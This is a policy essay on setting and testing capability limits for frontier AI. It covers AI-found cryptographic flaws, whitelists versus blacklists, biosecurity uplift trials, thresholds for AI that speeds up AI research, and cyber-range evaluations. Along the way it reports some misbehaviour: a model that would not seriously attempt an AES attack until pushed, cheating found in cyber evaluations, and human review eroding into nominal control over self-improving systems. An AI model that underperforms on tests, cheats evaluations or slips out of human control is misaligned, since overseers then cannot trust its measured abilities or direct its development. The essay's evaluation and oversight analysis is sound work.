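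Scores on two skills can be highly correlated across models even if each model is much better at one skill than the other. Suppose three successive models score 60, 75 and 90 on programming, and 20, 35 and 50 on a test of some restricted skill. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, yet every model is much weaker at the restricted skill. If the limit for that skill is 40, the first two models pass and the third fails, though its developer may have worked only on programming.

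The lag gives a regulator some time only if someone keeps measuring what models can do. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* points out that abilities absent in one generation of models have appeared in the next, and recommends testing each new model for any ability that earlier models were found to lack.

### A field that was missing from the list: cryptography in 2026

Retesting helps only in fields that someone has thought to test, and a list can omit an important one, such as cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. *PropensityBench* required its domains to involve abilities that future models could feasibly acquire. That criterion is reasonable, but applying it requires a forecast. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that language models had gone in one year from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed for years. Someone drawing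 up a list in mid-2025 would have had little reason to include codebreaking.

California's SB 53 also does not name the ability to find mathematical weaknesses in ciphers. The law's nearest categories are helping with weapons and carrying out an unsupervised cyberattack, and a model that finds such a weakness under a researcher's supervision does neither. A broad reading of "cyber" could cover the ability, but testers would probably still miss it. A standard cyber test gives a model faulty code and asks for a working exploit, and a model could do badly at that and still be good at the mathematics of ciphers.

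The HAWK result made the ability public. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a browser, for example, check that a website is authentic. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers, which could break most signatures now in use, and submitted it to a US government competition for new standards. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Its security depended on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's lattice.

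Several copies of Mythos worked together to find an attack, using mathematical software and published papers. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another worked out how to use it. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on managing the project. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

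The attack halves HAWK's effective key size, so the designers would have to double the keys to restore the intended security. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK, so no one's data was at risk.

A second result in the same announcement shows how hard it can be to test for unlisted abilities. Anthropic also asked Mythos to improve attacks on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. At first the model wouldn't seriously try, and reported that there was nothing easy to find. After blunt encouragement, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. An evaluator who had stopped after the first attempt would have recorded that the model couldn't do it. Two researchers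 took nearly a month to check the attack. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can verify an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code, whereas subtler speed-ups may need experts to check them even when the model supplies a formal proof.

The earlier findings concerned schemes that nobody used, but on 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's new quantum-resistant standards. The companies reported them to the government, restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping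 to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research except in tightly defined teams that coordinate with the agency (HeadTopics, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that it's unclear whether every company complied. He adds that the companies haven't cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that the administration has quietly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. If these reports are right, officials in effect added a restricted domain within months, but without a published rule, so outsiders can't tell where the line is.

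Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argues against slowing this research, although she accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing a flaw in a system people rely on (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Cryptographers trust a scheme because many people have tried and failed to break it. No one can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause mostly holds back the people who would have reported the flaw. Goldwasser discloses in the essay that she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products.

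I find this mostly persuasive for cryptography. Many governments and companies could afford $100,000 for an attack like the one on HAWK once they had a comparable model. Defenders can also act on what they learn by moving to a different algorithm. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), says there could not be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, since the internet is already changing its algorithms.

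The argument is weaker if the attack needs far more computing power than rivals have, or if rivals can steal the finished work, which VandeHei says some intelligence officials fear. It also doesn't apply as easily to weapons biology, because people can't be patched the way software can. The companies' safeguards aren't entirely consistent with the argument either. The companies quote Goldwasser against slowing legitimate research, but a safeguard that stops a model from helping to attack widely used ciphers will also hinder academics who want to test them.

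### Blacklists and whitelists

A blacklist names the restricted domains and permits all others, while a whitelist names the permitted domains and restricts all others. A domain that nobody considered is therefore permitted under a blacklist but restricted under a whitelist.

If a blacklist omits a dangerous field, AI's ability in that field can grow legally, and perhaps unmeasured, until somebody discovers it by chance. Cryptography was a fairly lucky case, since the developers found the weaknesses themselves and reported them. If a whitelist omits a harmless field, people lose whatever the system would have done for them, and that loss is easy to overlook. If a whitelist had kept AI out of codebreaking, HAWK might have moved closer to becoming a standard with its flaw undiscovered.

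Self-modification strengthens the case for a whitelist. Regulators who write a blacklist have to anticipate what a system might become, and they are more likely to miss something if the system keeps changing. Suppose each round of changes has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous ability that isn't on the list. The chance that this happens at least once is about 2% over two rounds, but it rises to 1 − 0.99^80, or about 55%, over 80 rounds, the number the Darwin Gödel Machine ran in two weeks. The 1% is invented and real rounds wouldn't be independent, but a risk per round that seems tolerable for a product with two releases a year can be too high for a system that changes several times a day.

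One argument against a whitelist is that people pay for a general model largely because it can do things nobody listed beforehand. One user wants help reading a seventeenth-century will, and another wants to know why a beehive is failing. An official list that covered all such requests would hardly restrict anything, and a short one would turn the model into a set of single-purpose products.

A whitelist of fields also protects less than one might expect. Any plausible whitelist from 2025 would have included mathematics and programming, which Mythos used to break HAWK. To enforce a whitelist of *abilities*, testers would have to show that a system can do nothing important outside the permitted fields, including fields they have never thought of, and no one knows how to test for that.

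Whitelists work better for things an inspector can see, such as the changes a system makes to itself. A rule could let a coding agent change how it views files and how often it retries a task, and require approval for anything else. Zhang and colleagues imposed a loose version of this rule by restricting the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes to Python code. A permitted change can still improve a restricted ability, since a better file viewer is also useful for hacking. But people would have fewer kinds of change to examine and could more easily trace a surprising result to its cause.

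A regime could blacklist certain capabilities and whitelist the ways a model may change itself. Users would keep a general tool, and the strictest control would apply to self-modification, which makes the blacklist go out of date. The burden would fall on developers of self-modifying systems, whose most valuable improvements may be ones that nobody thought to whitelist.

### Narrower lines

The difficulty arguably comes from trying to regulate whole fields. Instead of deciding whether "biology" is permitted, regulators can write a rule that specifies a task, who receives help with it, and how much help is too much.

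The joint statement separates domains to a small extent, since it refers to new attacks on widely used cryptography but not to other work in the field. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues for tests of specific tasks, such as writing a working exploit for code with known flaws. These tests work on small specialised systems as well as on large models. Limiting Astra's strongest abilities to trusted testers drew a line based on who could use them.

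Developers already judge how much help a model gives by comparing it with other models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) bases its decision about biological weapons partly on a trial and an outside evaluation, which found that the model gave no gain in the scale, sophistication or accessibility of harmful activity over a comparable open model. A regulator can check a claim like this, at least in principle.

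To see what precision gains and loses, take a vague restriction of the kind that often appears in policy proposals:

> An AI system must not have dangerous biological capabilities.

One tester could fail any model that can explain how viruses spread, and another could pass anything short of a complete recipe. Jin and colleagues supply a useful definition of an actor, someone with general scientific literacy but no expertise in the field, who can question a commercial model repeatedly and has no laboratory. With that actor and a comparison like Beam's, the rule might become:

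> Two similar groups try to produce a workable plan for making an agent on the official list. Members of both groups have a general scientific education but no training in biology and no laboratory. One group has the system's help, and the other has internet search and the best openly available model. The system fails if the first group's success rate is more than 10 percentage points higher than the second's.

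This limit is much easier to test, and a model would no longer fail for giving a textbook explanation of viruses. Testers could have one group write plans with the model's help and a comparison group write them without it, using harmless stand-ins for the listed agents. Experts would then grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. If 5% of the comparison group succeeded, the model would pass if 12% of the group using it succeeded, but fail if 18% did.

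The effect that the new rule depends on is still hard to measure. With 100 people in each group and true success rates of 5% and 15%, chance alone could move the measured gap by about 8 percentage points in either direction. A trial of 200 people could therefore show a trivial effect or a large one, and a regulator would need a bigger trial or a rule about which side an unclear result favors.

It also misses things that the vague version arguably covered, most obviously help to experts. A trained virologist with a laboratory is far more able to make a weapon than the amateur in the trial, and o3's troubleshooting result suggests that models can help such people too. The system could greatly speed up the virologist's work and still pass. The trial also misses practical help at the bench, because it ends with a written plan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models can now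 give real-time advice over video and audio, which might matter more to a beginner than a better plan would.

The official list of agents raises the problem of unlisted domains again on a smaller scale, because a new pathogen would not be on it. A model that helped design one, perhaps together with specialised biological software, would not have helped with any listed agent.

Comparing each new model with the best open model creates a subtler gap, because small increases can add up. If each model in a series raises amateurs' success rate by 8 points over the best open model at the time, and becomes openly available before the next one arrives, every model passes, but after five of them the success rate has risen by 40 points. A fixed baseline, such as internet search without AI, would prevent this drift, but it could also make a developer withhold a model that adds nothing to what anyone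 can already download.

For self-improving systems, the most serious omission may be that the rule measures only how much a system helps a person. Jin and colleagues explicitly leave long-running autonomous agents out of their definition. An agent that planned an experiment and ordered the materials itself would give no help of that kind, so the trial could find no effect. A second clause could cover what a system can do alone, but the drafter could not set that limit by comparing two groups of amateurs and would have to state directly how much biological capability an unsupervised system is allowed to have.

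## The threshold for AI that builds AI

Rules limit AI capabilities in weapons biology and hacking because people, or an AI agent acting alone, could use them to do damage. The ability to do AI research should also be limited, even though it harms nobody directly, because a developer whose models have it will reach all the other limits sooner.

Suppose models gain 10 points a year on a test of some hazardous skill, and the best model is 20 points below the limit. Models will reach the limit in two years, so if safeguards take nine months to build and check, regulators have 15 months to spare. If AI then doubles the pace of research, models will reach the limit in one year and regulators will have only three months to spare, even though nobody has changed the limit or set out to teach the skill. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic acknowledged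 in the prospectus for its stock market listing that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

Developers also have more reason to want this ability than any other on the list, because it speeds up their own work. They use it mostly in-house, so although outsiders can test whether a released model helps people make nerve agents, they can't easily see how much the same model speeds up its developer's work.

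### How three companies define it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a voluntary policy with thresholds for AI that builds AI. OpenAI's are in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and DeepMind's are in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

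| Threshold | What counts as crossing it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Worker equivalent |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Worker equivalent or rate |
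| Anthropic, replacement | A model could stand in for all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | Worker equivalent |
| Anthropic, acceleration | The company makes or expects two years' progress in one, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase | Rate |
| DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Rate |
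| DeepMind, automation | A model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Task, roughly |

A worker equivalent is easy to picture, and a company can in principle test for it before using a model. In practice, Anthropic has relied a good deal on asking its staff. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a survey of 18 researchers about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on its surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if respondents talked their answers through. In 2025, a model that could fully automate an entry-level Anthropic researcher's job would have triggered stronger security, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security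 safeguards for its AI models*. The current policy's threshold concerns the whole research staff, which is a much higher bar.

METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already criticised this kind of evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It thought the report's staff survey was weak evidence about risk because of its small sample and its framing, and because people are poorly calibrated on such questions. Its more basic objection was that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Anthropic describes Claude as matching or beating skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but much worse at choosing goals. A model like that can't replace the research staff, but it could still multiply their output.

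A threshold based on the rate of progress measures acceleration directly, but a tester who has only the model can't check it, because the rate describes a company's progress over a year. Anthropic's version is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and Zinner gives the conditions for meeting it. The company must compare its pace with both the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest pace it has sustained without them. It must also seem likely that progress would accelerate even more if the trend continued. Doubling each researcher's productivity doesn't count as doubling progress.

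The companies also set their thresholds at very different rates of progress, so a regulator who wanted to adopt the industry's threshold would have to choose among them. A company whose progress had doubled because of AI would be over Anthropic's threshold and arguably over DeepMind's, since doubling surely counts as "substantial". It would still be well short of the fivefold speed in OpenAI's Critical definition.

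DeepMind's automation threshold comes closest to describing a testable task. A tester could give a model the same job as a team and compare their results and costs. But a team's job often depends on what other teams supply, and a model that did the job well might still be bad at deciding which jobs were worth doing.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether any company is near such a line comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data. They studied training compute, headcount, AI use and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

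They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They based this on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the company's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

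The result depends on the method of analysis and the models included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in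 2027*, points out that with public models alone one could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Part of the evidence for a sustained acceleration therefore comes from models that outsiders can't test.

A ratio can also be high because its baseline is low. If Anthropic now gained 15 points a year on some index, that would be a doubling from a baseline of 7.5 points a year, but only a 1.5-fold increase from a baseline of 10. METR lists reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration, including an unusually slow early period and the index's focus on tasks that are easy to check. It also lists reasons the estimate may be too low, including signs that some growth rates have risen again recently.

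Readers can't settle these questions themselves because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

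That is a real drawback of transparency. A description of how to accelerate AI research helps people do AI research, much as a detailed assessment of a pathogen can help someone make it. But the drawback applies only to publication. Anthropic could show the full report to a government evaluator without giving competitors anything, and a regulator enforcing a rate threshold would need at least that much access. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it received free tokens, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A regulator with a legal right to the data could criticise redactions without risking its access.

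### A threshold crossed by forecast

Anthropic's public statements about its own threshold changed several times in about three months. In its public August risk report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Its central estimate in the private version was just under two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking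 they hadn't.

The prospectus went through three versions. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and said that it "may imminently meet" its definition. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company had not yet designated any current model as meeting it. On 10 November, Zinner found, Anthropic dropped that reassurance and said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. This is compatible with its statement a day earlier that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably did not meet the threshold, because that statement concerned only one model.

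Counting expectations as well as observations is sensible because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for a clear trend would respond about a year late. But a forecast is even harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic hasn't said publicly which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone who didn't follow securities filings could easily have missed the disclosure.

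A legal threshold would also need a rule for handling uncertainty. METR's interval for the benchmark trend runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic would be over the line if the law required only the upper end to pass 2, but under it if the lower end had to pass 2. Under the second rule, the company could stay below the line for some time while progress really was twice as fast.

Crossing Anthropic's threshold doesn't oblige the company to stop or slow down. Under its policy, it plans to record critical AI development activity and have AI search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. It also plans more security research, systematic alignment assessments and risk reports with outside review. The policy includes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. (Its 14-day waiting period, announced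 on 30 November, is a separate measure.) OpenAI's framework is stricter at its much higher Critical level, where the company is supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind checked in October 2026 whether its own progress was speeding up and found no significant change, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

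In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was using the term loosely, to mean AI that helps build its successors.

The remark and the October finding could both be right. Research often gets harder as a field uses up its easier ideas. Suppose this would have cut a company's progress from 10 points a year to 7, but AI help kept it at 10. AI would then be a major factor, responsible for 3 of every 10 points, yet the trend line would be straight. A threshold that compares the rate of progress with past progress would miss AI's contribution. Anthropic's would probably miss it too, since the company also compares its pace with the fastest it has sustained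 without AI. It's also possible that DeepMind's pace changed after October, or that its chief was speaking generously about the product.

OpenAI says that its GPT-6 Astra model is below High for self-improvement. Its agents' 46% success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours fits that judgement fairly well, since a good mid-career engineer would finish most of them. The comparison isn't decisive, though, because High concerns the help researchers get, and an assistant that fails half the time can still help a lot if each attempt takes little effort and failures are easy to spot.

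### Who gets credit for a doubling

All the rate thresholds require someone to say why progress sped up. Faster progress can come from more computing power, more or better staff, or AI help, and these usually grow together. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 20, and suppose the causes multiply. Each row here produces the same doubling:

| Explanation | Compute | Staff | AI help | Overall |
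|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigger company | 1.6 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Mixture | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.45 | 2.0 |
| AI only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Benchmark scores can't distinguish between these rows. An investigator needs records of compute and hiring, and some estimate of what each contributes.

Even with perfect records, AI's share of the 10 extra points in the mixture depends on the calculation. If the company gave up AI help but kept its new chips and staff, it would gain about 14 points a year instead of 20, so AI seems to account for about 6 of the 10. If it had added AI help to its old chips and staff, it would have gone from 10 points a year to 14.5, so AI seems to account for 4.5. Both calculations are correct, but only the first attributes most of the doubling to AI, so a rule that used "most" as its threshold would have to specify the calculation. Anthropic's wording, "a substantial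 part", is vague enough to avoid this particular problem.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. If that is right, simple subtraction suggests that Anthropic would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR is confident that a faster build-up of training compute did not cause the acceleration, which counts against part of the explanation that Anthropic sped up because it became a bigger company.

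However, training is only one use of compute. The policy writer Dean Ball notes in the newsletter Hyperdimensional that AI agents that write code, design experiments and generate data run on inference compute (the computing power that operates a finished model), and that every frontier laboratory has expanded this enormously. If a company buys ten times as many chips to run ten times as many agents, the resulting speed-up depends on both, so it could be credited to either the chips or the agents.

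The cause may also have changed partway through the period. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances that led to Mythos Preview and concluded that the AI models of the time had not given them significant help. Todd also doubted that AI help could explain that jump. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. A single trend line starting in October 2025 would therefore mix a jump that mostly had other causes with later gains that AI mostly produced.

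Staff report large productivity gains from AI, but their reports are hard to convert into a rate. In February, Anthropic's researchers reported a median twofold gain from Claude Opus 4.6, and by October employees using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. The October answers came from informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence. In the spring, METR (2026) had surveyed people on their AI use, and their median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated their gains.

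Even if the twelvefold figure were true, research as a whole could speed up by much less. Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, with five days of people's work and five days of waiting for experiments to run. Making the people 12 times faster cuts the cycle to about 5.4 days, a speed-up of 1.85. Even if their work took no time, the speed-up would be only 2. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly estimates that at an earlier stage, when engineering was about 1.6 times as fast, overall progress was only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. The effect was smaller because engineering is one part of the labour, better algorithms also need compute for experiments, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data.

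METR researcher Kwa (2026), whose conclusions some colleagues dispute, instead based an estimate on the amount of code produced. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. That is a big assumption, and the estimate is again of researchers' output rather than the rate at which models improve.

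These methods roughly agree, which gives some support to METR's view that AI is now a major cause, but the agreement is too rough to determine whether a company is at 1.8 or 2.2.

### Weak and strong recursion

Ball, who works at OpenAI and was writing in a personal capacity, thinks much of the alarm over METR's study comes from confusing weak recursion with strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. Metalsmiths, for example, used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. Strong recursion corresponds to full recursive self-improvement, which Ball says no technology has achieved, as far as anyone knows.

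He reads METR's study as good evidence of weak recursion. The doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people usually specify them. METR's interviews support him, since employees said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

Ball favours laws that keep people in practical control of AI development, which would rule out strong recursion, but opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI. Faster progress in biology could bring new medicines as well as new dangers, and the software flaws that AI finds were already there for someone to exploit. All frontier developers' safety plans also rely on capable AI for monitoring, security and alignment research, so a ban could leave their systems less safe. Ball still thinks the risks of weak recursion justify placing outside evaluators in the largest companies, disclosure of worrying incidents, and audits.

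OpenAI has an obvious interest in this conclusion because it uses AI heavily in its own research and aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. Its argument still deserves an answer on its merits, and the part about safety research is strong. A ban that stopped companies from using AI to monitor AI would be hard to defend.

The main objection is that weak recursion can turn into strong recursion without a visible step. Huang's *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a loop that may begin weak, partial and heavily supervised, after which the question becomes which parts of the work still need people. The list of those parts can shrink a little at a time. People at Anthropic used to supply both the goal and the method for an engineering problem, and now often supply only the goal. METR heard of "signs of life" in fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training.

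An engineer who spends eight hours a day approving changes that AI systems propose has 24 minutes for each change if there are 20 a day, less than two and a half minutes if there are 200, and about 14 seconds if there are 2,000. The company still has a human reviewer and its approval records look the same, but at some point in that increase the engineer stops controlling anything. Anthropic acknowledged a version of this in its prospectus, warning that it might lose sight of processes that could become hard for any group of people to understand and control.

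Ball could fairly reply that a distinction can be useful even when the change is gradual. People get drunk by degrees, but the law can still set a limit for drivers because police can measure alcohol in the blood. Ball's standard is control "not just in name but in actual fact". That seems to be the right standard, but none of the six thresholds in the companies' policies measures it. Thresholds based on rates register the effects of weak recursion, and those based on worker equivalents measure whether AI could do without people, not whether people still understand and direct what it does.

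An auditor could measure at least part of this by slipping deliberately faulty changes into the engineer's queue and counting how many the engineer catches. If the share caught fell from 90% to 40% over six months, the company would be losing control of its development process, even if its models were still far from replacing the research staff.

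## Testing whether a system is inside its limits

To test a system against a limit on ability, the tester chooses tasks that represent the restricted ability, gets the best performance they can out of the system, scores it, compares the score with the threshold, and leaves a margin for anything the test missed. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a test that illustrates most of these steps and shows how quickly models can go from always failing to always passing.

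### The Zero Energy test

Under OpenAI's policy, a model can reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity by devising and carrying out new attack strategies against well-defended targets when given only a general goal. AISI couldn't test this on real companies, so it built Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research. As Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains, each model started on a computer connected to the network, without login details, and had to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems. AISI told the models only this objective.

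The meaning of a test result depends on how closely the tasks match real conditions. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI's simulated network took five months to design, build and secure, and that unlike AISI's earlier ones it had no deliberately planted way in. But it was small, with no cloud services or real users, and nobody was watching for intruders. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation. A company with a good security team would be harder to break into than this network, but many other companies would be easier. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre noted that the network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

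To elicit the models' capabilities, AISI switched off their cyber safeguards. Otherwise it would have measured mostly refusals and might have ranked the models in the wrong order. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get past the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so Astra could have scored lower than Sol despite being better at hacking.

Testers must also decide how long a model may keep trying. AISI says that caps on steps, time or spending keep tests affordable and comparable, and that they did little harm until recently, because most models got stuck early and extra budget rarely helped. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI showed that raising the caps now changes both the measured ability and how fast the best models seem to improve. The work covered seven benchmarks, and newer models gained the most from bigger budgets, according to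 The Decoder. If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is only a minimum estimate of its ability.

A run counted as a success only if the model got the password. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run overall took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

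AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical. That conclusion required judgement, because the Critical threshold refers to hardened targets in general and AISI had tested only one.

### Why success and failure count differently

Completing a task proves that a system can do it, but a system that fails may still have the ability. It may have had too few attempts, too small a budget, poor tools or a badly worded instruction, or it may not have tried.

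Even when a model succeeds, testers have to read the record of the run to check that it solved the intended problem. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers also have to check where the model started. A faulty router setting in Zero Energy let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. In a statement quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI described this as starting from "assumed compromise". The 23 successes therefore show that the models can take over such a network from a foothold inside it, but not that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

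AISI is careful about what it concludes from a failed test. When Claude Mythos Preview couldn't complete a simulated attack on industrial control equipment, AISI wrote that this didn't necessarily show the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck earlier, on ordinary office computers. Its performance was also still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. The Decoder reported that a newer version of Mythos later completed both that simulation and AISI's other one. The newer version had different weights, so its success doesn't prove the first version could have done the same, but a regulator who had recorded in April that Mythos couldn't attack industrial equipment would soon have had to correct the entry.

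The same caution applies to Sol's failures on Zero Energy. AISI said Sol might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different set-up, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026).

### What a run of failures can rule out

Statistics can put a number on part of this uncertainty. Call the system's true chance of success on each attempt p, and assume that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, set this chance equal to 5%. For 100 failures:

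(1 − p)^100 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

A system that fails all 100 trials could still have a true success rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would succeed roughly 300 times in 10,000 attempts. When every trial fails, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, which works well for more than about 30 trials.

The last column of this table shows what the trials would cost at $168 each, GPT-6.2 Astra's median for Zero Energy.

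| Trials, all failures | Highest plausible success rate | Successes that rate would give in 10,000 attempts | Cost of the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | about 2,200 | $2,016 |
| 100 | 3% | about 300 | $16,800 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 30 | $168,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 1 | $5 million |

By the same reasoning, twelve successes in a row imply a true success rate of at least 78%. A dozen runs are therefore plenty to show a model is dangerous, but showing that it's safe takes many more.

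A 3% success rate can matter because an attacker needs to succeed only once. At that rate, the first success comes after about 33 attempts on average, which would cost $5,600 at $168 each. Whether the failed attempts matter depends on the ability. A hacker who fails 32 times might be caught if a security team is watching, but someone who uses a model to search for flaws in a copy of a program can fail repeatedly without anyone noticing.

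The calculation accounts only for bad luck. It estimates how often the system would succeed *in the set-up that was tested*, so more trials don't help if the set-up is poor. If the researchers who tested Mythos on the weakened AES cipher had only repeated their first request, and the model had refused a hundred times to try seriously, the formula would still have given 3%, a worthless estimate of what the model could do.

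### From never to always

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. OpenAI released all three of the tested models between July and November. A regulator who relied on this test would have seen one model fail every attempt and then, a few months later, two models succeed every time.

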